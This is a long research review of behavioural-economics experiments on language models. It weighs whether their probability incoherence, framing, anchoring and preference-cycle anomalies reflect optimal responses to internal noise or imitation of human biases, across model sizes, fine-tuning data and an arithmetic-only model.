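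Shrinkage toward 50 percent does predict a common direction of error for claims made of several parts, which were among Potash's hardest problems. It always makes the direct answer higher than the other answers imply. One such claim, about an invented publisher, has a 45.8 percent probability of being true. It can be true only if the company publishes a certain author, which has a probability of 48.7 percent, and if the company does, the claim's probability is 93.9 percent. Suppose a model correctly gives the claim zero probability if the company does not publish the author, but moves its other answers a fifth of the way toward 50 percent. Its direct answer becomes 46.6 percent, and the other two become 49.0 and 85.1 percent. The product of those two is 41.7 percent, so the direct answer is too high by 0.20 in log-odds.

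Haiku and DeepSeek did lean this way on such claims. Haiku leaned by 0.22 when the problem stated the probabilities. When the problem described them in words, DeepSeek leaned the same way by 0.19, but Gemini leaned the opposite way by 0.32. Simple shrinkage toward 50 percent can't explain Gemini's result. Copying people doesn't easily explain it either, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true. Potash suggests that the failures come from how each model was trained.

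Some persistent errors are clearly mistakes of method. One problem asked what share of 300 batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35 percent, the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those batteries came from a production line whose slowly charged batteries lasted better, so the correct answer was 60.5 percent. DeepSeek had worked out every number it needed, so it had lost no information that shrinkage could have compensated for.

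### Accuracy and coherence

In every model, direct answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. The correlation is compatible with the claim that incoherence improves accuracy, because the Bayesian Sampler predicts it. According to the Sampler, a person who imagines more cases needs less correction, so she is both more coherent and more accurate. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* finds that coherence and accuracy go together in people and shows that the Sampler is enough to reproduce this.

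A more relevant comparison is between the same model's accuracy before and after it is made more coherent. Replacing each direct answer with the figure calculated from the model's other answers would close the gap between them. In Potash's data, this would have increased the average error for Haiku, Opus, DeepSeek and GLM, and reduced it for Gemini, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, by at most 0.07. The increases don't show that incoherence was useful, because the calculated figure combines several uncertain answers, and errors in any of them can make it less accurate.

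### Rewording noise is only a proxy

Noise optimality concerns information lost inside the model, and rewording questions measures that loss imperfectly. Potash asked each question once in each wording and could not control the temperature of most of the models, so some of the variation he measured comes from random sampling of words. That variation would also appear if he repeated one wording. Researchers could separate it from the effects of information loss by repeating each wording several times.

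Rewording can also miss internal noise, because an error that stays the same in every wording, such as always valuing a particular $50 bicycle at $57, can still act like noise. Some of the persistent incoherence that varies between problems could be this kind of noise. DeepSeek's results are therefore better evidence against a link with rewording noise than against a link with internal noise in general.

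*Noise in Cognition* describes an experiment that tried to find where noise enters people's decisions. Participants combined several clues to choose the correct response, and the researchers varied the number of clues and possible responses. Noise that entered separately with each clue explained almost all the departures from ideal choices, although deterministic calculation mistakes could perhaps produce similar results. Potash's problems would allow a similar test, since they have one to three sources. If a model loses information each time it weighs a source, its errors should grow with the number of sources.

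### Asking for several estimates at once

Averaging several answers to the same question removes their scatter but not a bias caused by noise. If someone imagines eight cases for each answer, with b = 1, a sum that adds one more term than it subtracts will be too high by 0.10. The error is still 0.10 if she answers each question ten times and averages the answers. It would be only about 0.01 if she pooled all 80 cases before correcting.

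In November 2026, Jhang reported a method that uses fewer queries by asking a model for five estimates in one reply, with a weight for each. In one example, a model estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. When asked for a single answer, it gave 2 percent.

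Such estimates can't replace separate answers, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Averaging five estimates cuts the typical error by 55 percent if their errors are independent, but by only 4 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, covering several biases and both ways of asking, and 11 of them showed an effect in a definite direction. Only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum he had set for practical importance, and it was harmful. In that test, he told gpt-oss-120B that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. The right answer is 100 percent, but asking for five estimates increased the model's error by 10.68 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the same test fell by 4.19 points. Averaging is at a disadvantage here because no estimate can be above 100 percent, so any spread lowers the average.

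Results for anchoring were also mixed. On an index from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete influence), five estimates lowered the effect of an irrelevant number from 0.95 to 0.34 in the small model Qwen3-8B and raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120B. Jhang treats these figures as descriptive because they were not among the tests he could confirm.

A later experiment with four models tested whether the weights help. On problems that required updating a probability with new evidence, the average error was 5.05 points for a single estimate, 7.75 for several estimates and 10.51 for several estimates with weights. Counting every estimate in the last group equally changed the error by only 0.05 points, so asking for weights had made the estimates themselves worse. Neither an optimal response to noise nor the imitation of human biases explains this effect.

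Asking related questions together helped more. To test for the conjunction error, Jhang measured how far the probability a model gave to two things both being true exceeded the probability it gave to the less likely of the two. This figure was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower when GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave all the probabilities in one reply than when they answered separate prompts. A noisy system could improve this way because it can adjust its answers to fit each other. But a model that imitates people could improve too, because questions placed side by side look more like a logic exercise, which people tend to answer more carefully.

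## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

If incoherent choices are an optimal response to internal noise, anomalies should shrink as models become larger and less noisy, whereas if models are imitating human biases, anomalies should move toward the human rate, even if that means growing. In Zhu and Griffiths's test of probability judgments, larger models were less biased than smaller ones, but the pattern has been different for choices between gambles.

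### Human-like preferences and accurate beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 16 classic psychology questions. They chose three models from each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Six questions tested preferences and ten tested beliefs, such as whether the model ignores sample size. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 and classified each response as rational, human-like (the most common irrational answer among people) or other.

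One of the preference questions resembles the epidemic problem. Someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a coin flip to gain $1,000 or nothing. Someone who has just received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500 and the coin flip leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same pair of choices in all 100 responses, even though both versions were in the same prompt, while Llama 3 70B never did.

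Among the Claude models, the older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Beliefs went the other way. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the older model, was mostly right on two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Across all four families, the average differences in percentage points were as follows:

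| Comparison | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer minus older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger minus smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like preferences with size.

Falling noise could explain the improvement in beliefs, but so could better knowledge, since these questions have right answers that a larger model is more likely to have learned. The increase in preference anomalies is harder to reconcile with an optimal response to internal noise, because less noise should weaken them. Imitation could explain the increase if the smaller models started below the human rate.

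However, a model can give fewer rational answers without a matching increase in human-like ones. Of six preference questions, Haiku was mostly rational on three and mostly human-like on the other three. Opus was mostly rational on none and mostly human-like on four. On the remaining two, all its answers were neither rational nor human-like.

The scoring may also have made the weaker models look more rational than they were. In the question about the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts, the sure option was labeled B both times, and Bini and colleagues counted choosing B twice as rational. A model that favored the letter B regardless of the option would therefore have been scored as rational. They counted choosing the gamble twice as "other", although someone who likes risk could coherently do that. If larger models are less biased toward a particular letter, that alone could explain some of their apparent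 loss of rationality.

Bini and colleagues suspect that preferences became more human-like partly because developers of advanced models rely more on reinforcement learning from human ratings. They also suspect that beliefs improved partly because more data and computation help a model find statistical truths. They did not test either explanation, and their comparison can't isolate the effect of human ratings because developers used them in training all twelve models.

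Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predict people's lottery choices better than backbone models do. This only weakly supports the conjecture about ratings, because post-training may have helped mainly on lotteries where people choose as theory recommends.

### Forecasts and stock charts

Six of the twelve models could read charts, so Bini and colleagues gave them two further tasks. In one, the models saw a chart of 40 numbers and forecast what came next. Each number was a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest number is 50, the best forecast of the next one is 20. People typically forecast as if ρ were higher than it is.

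The three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) also overestimated ρ, most when it was low. The three larger models were close to the truth when forecasting one step ahead.

Shrinkage could explain this. A forecaster who can't judge ρ precisely from a chart should move her estimate toward the usual value for such series. If the usual value is 0.8 and she moves halfway toward it, she will estimate 0.4 when ρ is 0 and 0.7 when ρ is 0.6. A larger model that estimated ρ more precisely from the chart would need to adjust less. This is the result in the study that best fits noise optimality, but it would also occur if small models copied people's forecasts and large models had learned the correct method.

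The larger models overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead. Longer forecasts may be noisier, but the way Bini and colleagues calculated ρ also magnifies small forecast errors. With ρ at 0.4, only 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent, of today's number should remain after five steps. A forecast that kept 10 percent would imply a ρ of 0.63, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.1.

Telling the larger models the form of the equation that generated the series made their one-step forecasts more biased. True information shouldn't harm a forecaster who responds optimally to noise. Imitation doesn't predict the added bias either, because the same information had no effect on people's forecasts in the original experiment.

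In the investment task, the models saw charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more in a stock when the days that stand out on its chart had high returns. Bini and colleagues measured this tendency with an average of past returns that gives more weight to those days. They report that the larger models showed the same tendency more strongly than the smaller ones.

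Of the three larger models, only Claude 3 Opus clearly leaned toward the human pattern of investing more in stocks with a high average. The smaller models tended to invest less in these stocks. In the Gemini family, the estimated effect was −0.030 for the smaller model and about −0.008 for the larger one, which is the sum of two reported coefficients. GPT-4's effect was also close to zero. In two of the three families, then, eye-catching days had little effect on the larger model's investments.

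Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models more rational by asking them to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. If the anomalies came only from the character a model was playing, asking it to play a rational one should have had a larger effect.

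Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, backfired. On three questions about gambles, rational answers were 29 points less common than with the simple request, and human-like answers were about 20 points more common. This resembles Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that models adopt loss aversion after reading about it. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information interfered. Testing a summary of equal length on an unrelated subject would help to distinguish these explanations.

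### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper and colleagues tested newer models and a much wider range of sizes. They collected almost 2.9 million responses to their newly written scenarios and recorded how often each model gave the biased answer. The Qwen2.5 family is useful for comparing sizes because its models come from one release and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of biased answers for four of the family's seven models. The last column gives the percentage of the variation in scores that size accounts for across all the models.

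| Bias | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion | Explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 79 | 49 | 29 | 36 | 20 |
| Framing | 70 | 64 | 40 | 44 | 12 |
| Availability | 36 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Overattribution | 54 | 40 | 42 | 33 | 8 |
| Confirmation | 60 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Prospect theory | 59 | 38 | 34 | 37 | 5 |
| Anchoring | 44 | 42 | 28 | 24 | 2 |
| Representativeness | 57 | 53 | 60 | 60 | under 1 |

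Availability bias almost disappeared in the largest Qwen model. This is the tendency to judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, such as fearing a flight after hearing about an emergency landing. Framing bias and interpretation bias (reading an ambiguous event as good or bad) also fell considerably but remained common. Confirmation bias fell sharply between the smallest model and the 7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly. Averaged over all eight biases, the share of biased answers fell from 57 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 31 percent at 32 billion, and stayed at 31 percent at 72 billion.

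Larger models showed no less representativeness bias, which in these scenarios meant judging people's jobs by how they look. For example, a model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and that one wears overalls and the other a dress shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to say that the person in the shirt is the therapist. But clothes are some evidence about a person's job, so a model that reasons perfectly would also think this more likely. Neither noise nor imitation is therefore a reason to expect larger models to stop giving this answer.

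Some larger models were more biased than smaller ones. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the model with 9 billion parameters gave more biased answers than the one with 2 billion on framing (84 percent against 71), prospect theory (67 against 54) and representativeness (73 against 49). The 27-billion-parameter model was less biased than the 9-billion model on all three, but still more biased than the 2-billion model on representativeness.

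Anchoring was less common in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 than in the 3-billion one (36 percent versus 47 percent). A scoring rule may explain such results, because it counted irrelevant answers as unbiased. A very small model that often gives irrelevant answers would look more resistant to bias than it is.

Changing the sampling temperature had no detectable effect on seven of the eight biases, so those seven are unlikely to come from the random choice of words. Any noise that causes them must arise earlier, while the model computes its answer.

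Framing and prospect theory bias fell while the human-like preferences that Bini and colleagues measured rose, possibly because the questions differed in whether one option was better. In one of the examples that Knipper and colleagues give, the choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, 50 more than the sure option. In a framing example, one surgeon has an 11 percent death rate and the other an 83 percent success rate, so the second sounds better but has the higher death rate. In the question about the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts, however, the two options were worth the same.

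If later training rewards good results, a copied anomaly should behave this way, fading only where it makes results worse. Falling noise would also make harmful mistakes rarer, but it doesn't explain why an anomaly would grow where mistakes don't affect results. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the copying explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving one family of models the same gambles and gradually lowering the expected payoff of the human-like choice.

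### Preference cycles in newer models

Both studies mostly scored answers against a standard of rationality, and an answer can fail that standard without being incoherent. For example, someone who takes the guaranteed 100 coins may just dislike risk. Research on preference cycles tests coherence more directly.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave pairs of Quora questions to 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model had to choose one question from each pair and then answer it. Models that scored higher on a general index of AI performance had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67.

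Random choice alone produces cycles, so this result needs care. Suppose a model ranks three questions A, B and C in a fixed order, but in each pair picks the one it ranks higher only with probability *q*. The chance that its three choices form a cycle is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

If a model independently follows its ranking in each pairwise choice with probability *q*, its choices among three options form a cycle with probability *q*(1 − *q*). That is 25 percent when the model chooses at random, 21 percent when *q* is 0.7 and 9 percent when *q* is 0.9. Cycles therefore become rarer as preferences become stronger, even if the underlying ranking was coherent all along. Wang and colleagues found that preferences did become stronger with capability, and they ran every model at a temperature of 1, where sampling adds randomness to the choices. Their result is good evidence that more capable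 models choose more consistently, but weaker evidence about systematic intransitivity, the kind that selective integration would cause.

Some cycles also came from models that tended to choose the option in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. In a similar experiment with work tasks from various occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but cycles caused by position bias provide little evidence about whether models copy human preferences or compensate for noise.

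Preference cycles are already rare in some settings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores, where 1 means no cycles, from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Scores this high leave little room for larger models to improve. The models still violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option shouldn't change how a chooser compares the others. Decoy effects violate this rule, so a model with almost no cycles can still be susceptible to them.

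Coherence should also extend to new versions of the same options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this in response to a claim by Mazeika et al. (2025) that coherent values emerge as models grow. They took 100 statements describing outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. They had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a statement if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

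Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, passed 25 percent of these tests. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 percent, but the full-size GPT-5.4 passed only 41 percent. Mini also did best when the models reasoned before answering. This pattern doesn't fit noise that falls steadily as models get larger, though noise could still explain it if Mini is less noisy than the full-size model.

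The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a model that chose the same side every time would pass without responding to any improvement. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80 percent with reasoning, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58 percent of the tests. It had also written the versions, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-5.4 Nano showed a reliable trend in 86 percent of the tests, more than either larger model in its family. Its preferences usually moved in the right direction, but with small reversals.

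In a related test, *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) had eight models trade off competing goals as the stakes rose from trial to trial. The models' choices reliably changed with the stakes in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. Failing to respond to the stakes isn't necessarily incoherent, because a model might care so much about one goal that no stake offered would change its choice.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the failures they found, because it would have affected all subjects equally. Models answering without reasoning passed 68 percent of the tests about life and species but only about 40 percent of those about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which people disagree more in their writing.

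This doesn't follow, because noise reverses slight preferences more often than strong ones. If noise can shift a model's estimate of each outcome by up to one point, it will often reverse the order of two outcomes half a point apart, but never two that are three points apart. So if conflicting texts leave a model with only slight preferences about religion, the same amount of noise will cause more reversals on religion than on topics where its preferences are strong. The uneven results do suggest that training text matters, but its influence could work through noise as well as through imitation.

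### What changes along with size

Companies rarely release two models that differ only in size, and newer models usually learn from more text. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion. Any difference in their choices could come from the additional text or from changes in fine-tuning, but not from the number of parameters.

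Labels such as "smaller" can also be misleading. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on a widely used test of general knowledge. This comparison of sizes could instead be a comparison of an older model with a newer one.

Small models may inherit anomalies from large ones through distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash this way. If the larger model's policy suits its low level of noise, the smaller model may copy that policy despite being noisier. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation itself makes models more coherent, which could explain why Mini did better than the full-size GPT-5.4. They could not test this with released models.

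Exposure to the test questions is an especially serious problem for the study by Bini and colleagues because it could explain both halves of their result. Their 16 questions come from published research, some of it more than 50 years old, and a larger model trained on more text is more likely to have learned what was written about each one. For a belief question, such as the one about sample size, that text usually explains the right answer. For a preference question, it reports what most people chose, often with a sympathetic explanation. A model that had learned this literature better would become more accurate on beliefs and more human-like on preferences, even if its internal noise stayed the same and human raters had no influence on it. The downward trend in framing and prospect theory bias on the new scenarios by Knipper and colleagues is consistent with this account, though those scenarios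 also increased the loss from making the biased choice.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B come closer to a fair comparison, since they share a similar design and similar training data. But Meta also trained both on human ratings, and a larger model may respond differently to the same ratings. Wang and colleagues had no backbones to test, and Ajayi and colleagues had only one, GLM-4.5. That backbone passed 10 percent of their tests, while the post-trained version passed 80 percent without reasoning. The gap is large but hard to interpret, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the backbone from its probabilities and the post-trained version from its choices. When a model is scored from its probabilities, a drop of one percentage point counts as a failure, but a drop that small usually wouldn't change a decisive model's choices.

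A cleaner test would use backbones of several sizes trained on the same text and measure both the internal noise and the anomalies of each. The problems would have to be new, with some versions where the human-like choice doesn't lower the payoff and others where it does. Researchers could then give every backbone the same fine-tuning and see which differences appear only afterwards.

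## Experiments on pretraining data and fine-tuning

Released models rarely differ in only one respect, but researchers who train models themselves can change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable responses. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared backbones with their instruction-tuned versions on three biases. One was the decoy effect. Another was the certainty effect, people's extra liking for a sure thing. Given a 20 percent chance of $4,000 or a 25 percent chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the first. Given an 80 percent chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain, they tend to take the certain $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies

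0.20 u(4000) > 0.25 u(3000)

Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.80 u(4000) > u(3000), so the same person should also gamble in the second problem. No utility function fits the usual pair of choices.

The third was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. For example, people may accept "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent", although they would reject the same argument about invented things.

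Each bias score is the share of answers that match the bias when the biasing feature is present, minus the share that match it when the feature is absent. A score of 1 is a complete human-like bias, 0 is none, and a negative score is a bias in the opposite direction. The table gives scores before and after instruction tuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
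| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.19 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favoring the cheaper product | −0.17 → −0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy favoring the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.13 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Certainty and belief scores rose in every model, although the increases in T5's certainty effect and one of GPT-3's belief scores were not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed.

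Instruction tuning seems to create biases in these experiments, but a pretrained model can also score near zero for bias because it can't do the task. In the decoy tests, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were, so a decoy could hardly affect its choice. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias, which makes sense because a model that guesses at random has no belief bias.

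One extra test suggests that tuning can reveal an anomaly the backbone already had. Itzhak and colleagues showed models a few examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to teach them the format. The Mistral backbone's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's score without examples. The other backbones' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

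### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the backbone's influence from that of the tuning data by swapping the tuning data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Both models' training data are public. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which contains more than 1,000 kinds of language task. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each backbone on both collections, with three random seeds per combination, which gave twelve models.

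To save computing time, they used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. They also used LoRA, which leaves the backbone's parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

They then measured 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark about workplace decisions, with 1,000 test cases each. In one anchoring test, a manager decides what share of some equipment to use for a new testing protocol. The biased version first asks whether the manager intends to use more than 74 percent. The score is the difference between the answers with and without this question, divided by the larger answer. If the anchor raises the answer from 50 to 60 percent, the score is 10/60, or about 0.17. The other two biases were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. Itzhak and colleagues chose these because the original tuned versions of OLMo and T5 had shown them in opposite directions.

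Changing only the random seed could change a bias a lot. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 had framing scores of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. Their scores for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. All three scored 45 or 46 percent on a test of general knowledge. An experimenter who trains only one model of each kind could therefore easily mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the data.

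A wide spread between seeds reflects randomness in training. It is not evidence of internal noise that a policy could compensate for, because three models could differ from each other even if none of them lost any information when answering.

Averaging over the seeds gives a clearer picture. Five of the biases had these average scores:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
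|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing depended on the backbone, with all six OLMo models scoring higher than all six T5 models regardless of which data Itzhak and colleagues used to tune them. Loss aversion depended on the tuning data, and every model tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than every model tuned on Flan. Because the study examined 32 biases, one such pattern could be due to chance.

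### How strongly do models group by backbone?

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured how well the points formed groups. Their main measure was the silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and *b* is its average distance from those in the other group, its silhouette is

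(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if models are no nearer to their own group than to the other. Grouping the models by backbone gave 0.104, by tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. When Itzhak and colleagues scored each scenario separately instead of using one score per bias, the figures were 0.066 for backbone and 0.034 for tuning data.

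The backbone therefore mattered more, but both groupings were weak. Models with the same backbone were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different backbones. Sharing a backbone thus brought models only about 11 percent closer, and sharing tuning data about 4 percent. Converting the Calinski-Harabasz index, another reported measure, into a share of the total variation between models gives roughly 20 percent for backbone and 13 percent for tuning data, compared with about 9 percent expected for random groups.

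Most of the variation must come from the seeds and from particular combinations of backbone and data. The weak grouping casts doubt on the claim that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases", but it doesn't undermine the ranking of the two influences, because scatter from the seeds spreads out all the points and lowers both silhouette scores.

The experiments may also have understated the effect of fine-tuning because they tuned the models only lightly. The original Flan-T5, which had all its parameters trained on the full data, had a framing score of 0.44. This is much closer to the OLMo models' scores than to T5's average of 0.11 after LoRA tuning on part of the same data. The OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 showed loss aversion, but the original tuned version of OLMo did not, with a score of −0.02.

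As a check, Itzhak and colleagues took six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had fully tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by backbone and 0.014 when they were grouped by tuning data, much as before. This adds only modest support. One team had tuned all three Mistral models and other teams the Llama models, so differences in the teams' methods could look like differences between backbones. Also, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the division by backbone would score highest one time in ten even if neither backbone nor tuning data mattered.

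### What a backbone contains

A bias that comes from the backbone need not come from human text. OLMo and T5 were trained on different text, but they also differ in size, tokenization, training task and architecture. OLMo was trained to predict the next token, and it processes each word in a prompt using only the words up to that point. T5 was trained to fill in missing passages, and its encoder, which processes the prompt, also uses the words that come later. Any of these other differences could make the models group by backbone, even if both backbones had been trained on the same text.

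Noise optimality could also explain the grouping. A backbone fixes a model's number of dimensions and layers, and so how much information the model can keep while computing an answer. Two models with the same backbone should then have similar internal noise, and perhaps similar responses to it. But pretraining rewards good prediction, not good choices, so this explanation would still need a reason why pretraining favored the best policy for that noise.

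Wu, Guo and Yiu argued that anchoring is unavoidable when a model processes each word using only the words before it. If that restriction were the main cause, T5 should anchor less than OLMo, because T5 reads prompts without the restriction. T5 anchored more, which is some evidence that the restriction isn't the main cause. With only two backbones this isn't decisive, since T5's other features could have outweighed any benefit from reading prompts this way.

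The biases are also hard to find in the backbones themselves. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.00 on the certainty effect and 0.04 on belief bias with valid arguments, while T5 scored 0.09 and −0.03. After their developers tuned them, OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, and T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues directly observed that the two backbones react differently to the same tuning. They suppose, but did not directly observe, that each backbone contains a latent bias that tuning brings out.

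OLMo's result is a problem for the imitation explanation. Its score of −0.32 means that it accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable, whereas people accept them more often. If a backbone stores a copy of human bias, tuning should produce a bias in the same direction as people's.

A better test would be to pretrain copies of the same architecture on different text and then fine-tune them all in the same way. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as "costly and unrealistic", but it takes little compute with a very small model.

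### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a model that had never seen a sentence. Arithmetic-GPT has about 10 million parameters and the same general design as the GPT models. Its training text was a million equations such as

30*0.79-261*0.83=-192.93

People need these calculations to compare two gambles by expected value, or two delayed payments by their value today. The equations contained no choices, so the model had no human decisions to copy.

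Zhu and colleagues varied how the numbers in the equations were distributed and whether the signs of the answers were random. In the realistic versions, numbers appeared about as often as they do in life. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than middling ones, as in English phrases for likelihood, and small amounts were more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts. In the other versions, probabilities and amounts were evenly spread. The researchers also made a copy of each version with random signs, so that the model couldn't learn correct arithmetic.

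After training, Zhu and colleagues froze the model, gave it the calculation for each option in a choice problem, and recorded the numbers in its final layer. They then used a regression to predict from these numbers how often people had chosen each option. The table gives the percentage of the variation in human choices that each model explained on problems they had left out of the regression. About 15,000 people made the risky choices, and about 13,000 made the choices involving delays.

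| Source of the predictions | Risky choices | Delayed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic numbers, correct answers | 57.7 | 83.7 |
| Evenly spread numbers, correct answers | 56.4 | 81.5 |
| Realistic numbers, random signs | 38.5 | 68.3 |
| Evenly spread numbers, random signs | 38.5 | 54.0 |
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 33.1 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, reading the problems as text | 54.0 | 89.9 |
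| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3 | 84.9 |

On risky choices, a tiny model trained only on arithmetic did slightly better than Llama 3 70B, which was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Correct answers in the training data made the most difference, adding 18 to 19 points. Realistic numbers added only 1.3 points when the answers were correct. Even the untrained network explained a third of the variation, so the regression can explain much of it using any network that turns different problems into different numbers.

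Realistic numbers affected how the model represented probabilities and amounts. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal numbers for probabilities to a single scale, the scale compressed the middle probabilities and stretched those near 0 and 100 percent. On the best-fitting curve, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as about 5 points, and a rise from 90 to 100 percent counts as about 32. People weight probabilities in a similar way, which is the usual explanation for the certainty effect. The scale for amounts flattened as gains or losses grew, and was about 1.4 times as steep for losses as for gains, compared with about 2.25 times for people. The versions with evenly spread numbers or random signs showed fewer of these distortions.

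Number frequencies and practice at arithmetic were enough to produce distortions that resemble people's, which counts against the idea that a model must copy human choices to become human-like. Human writing still had an indirect influence, because the frequencies of the probabilities came from English phrases. But learning how often people mention a 99 percent chance is very different from learning that they prefer certainty.

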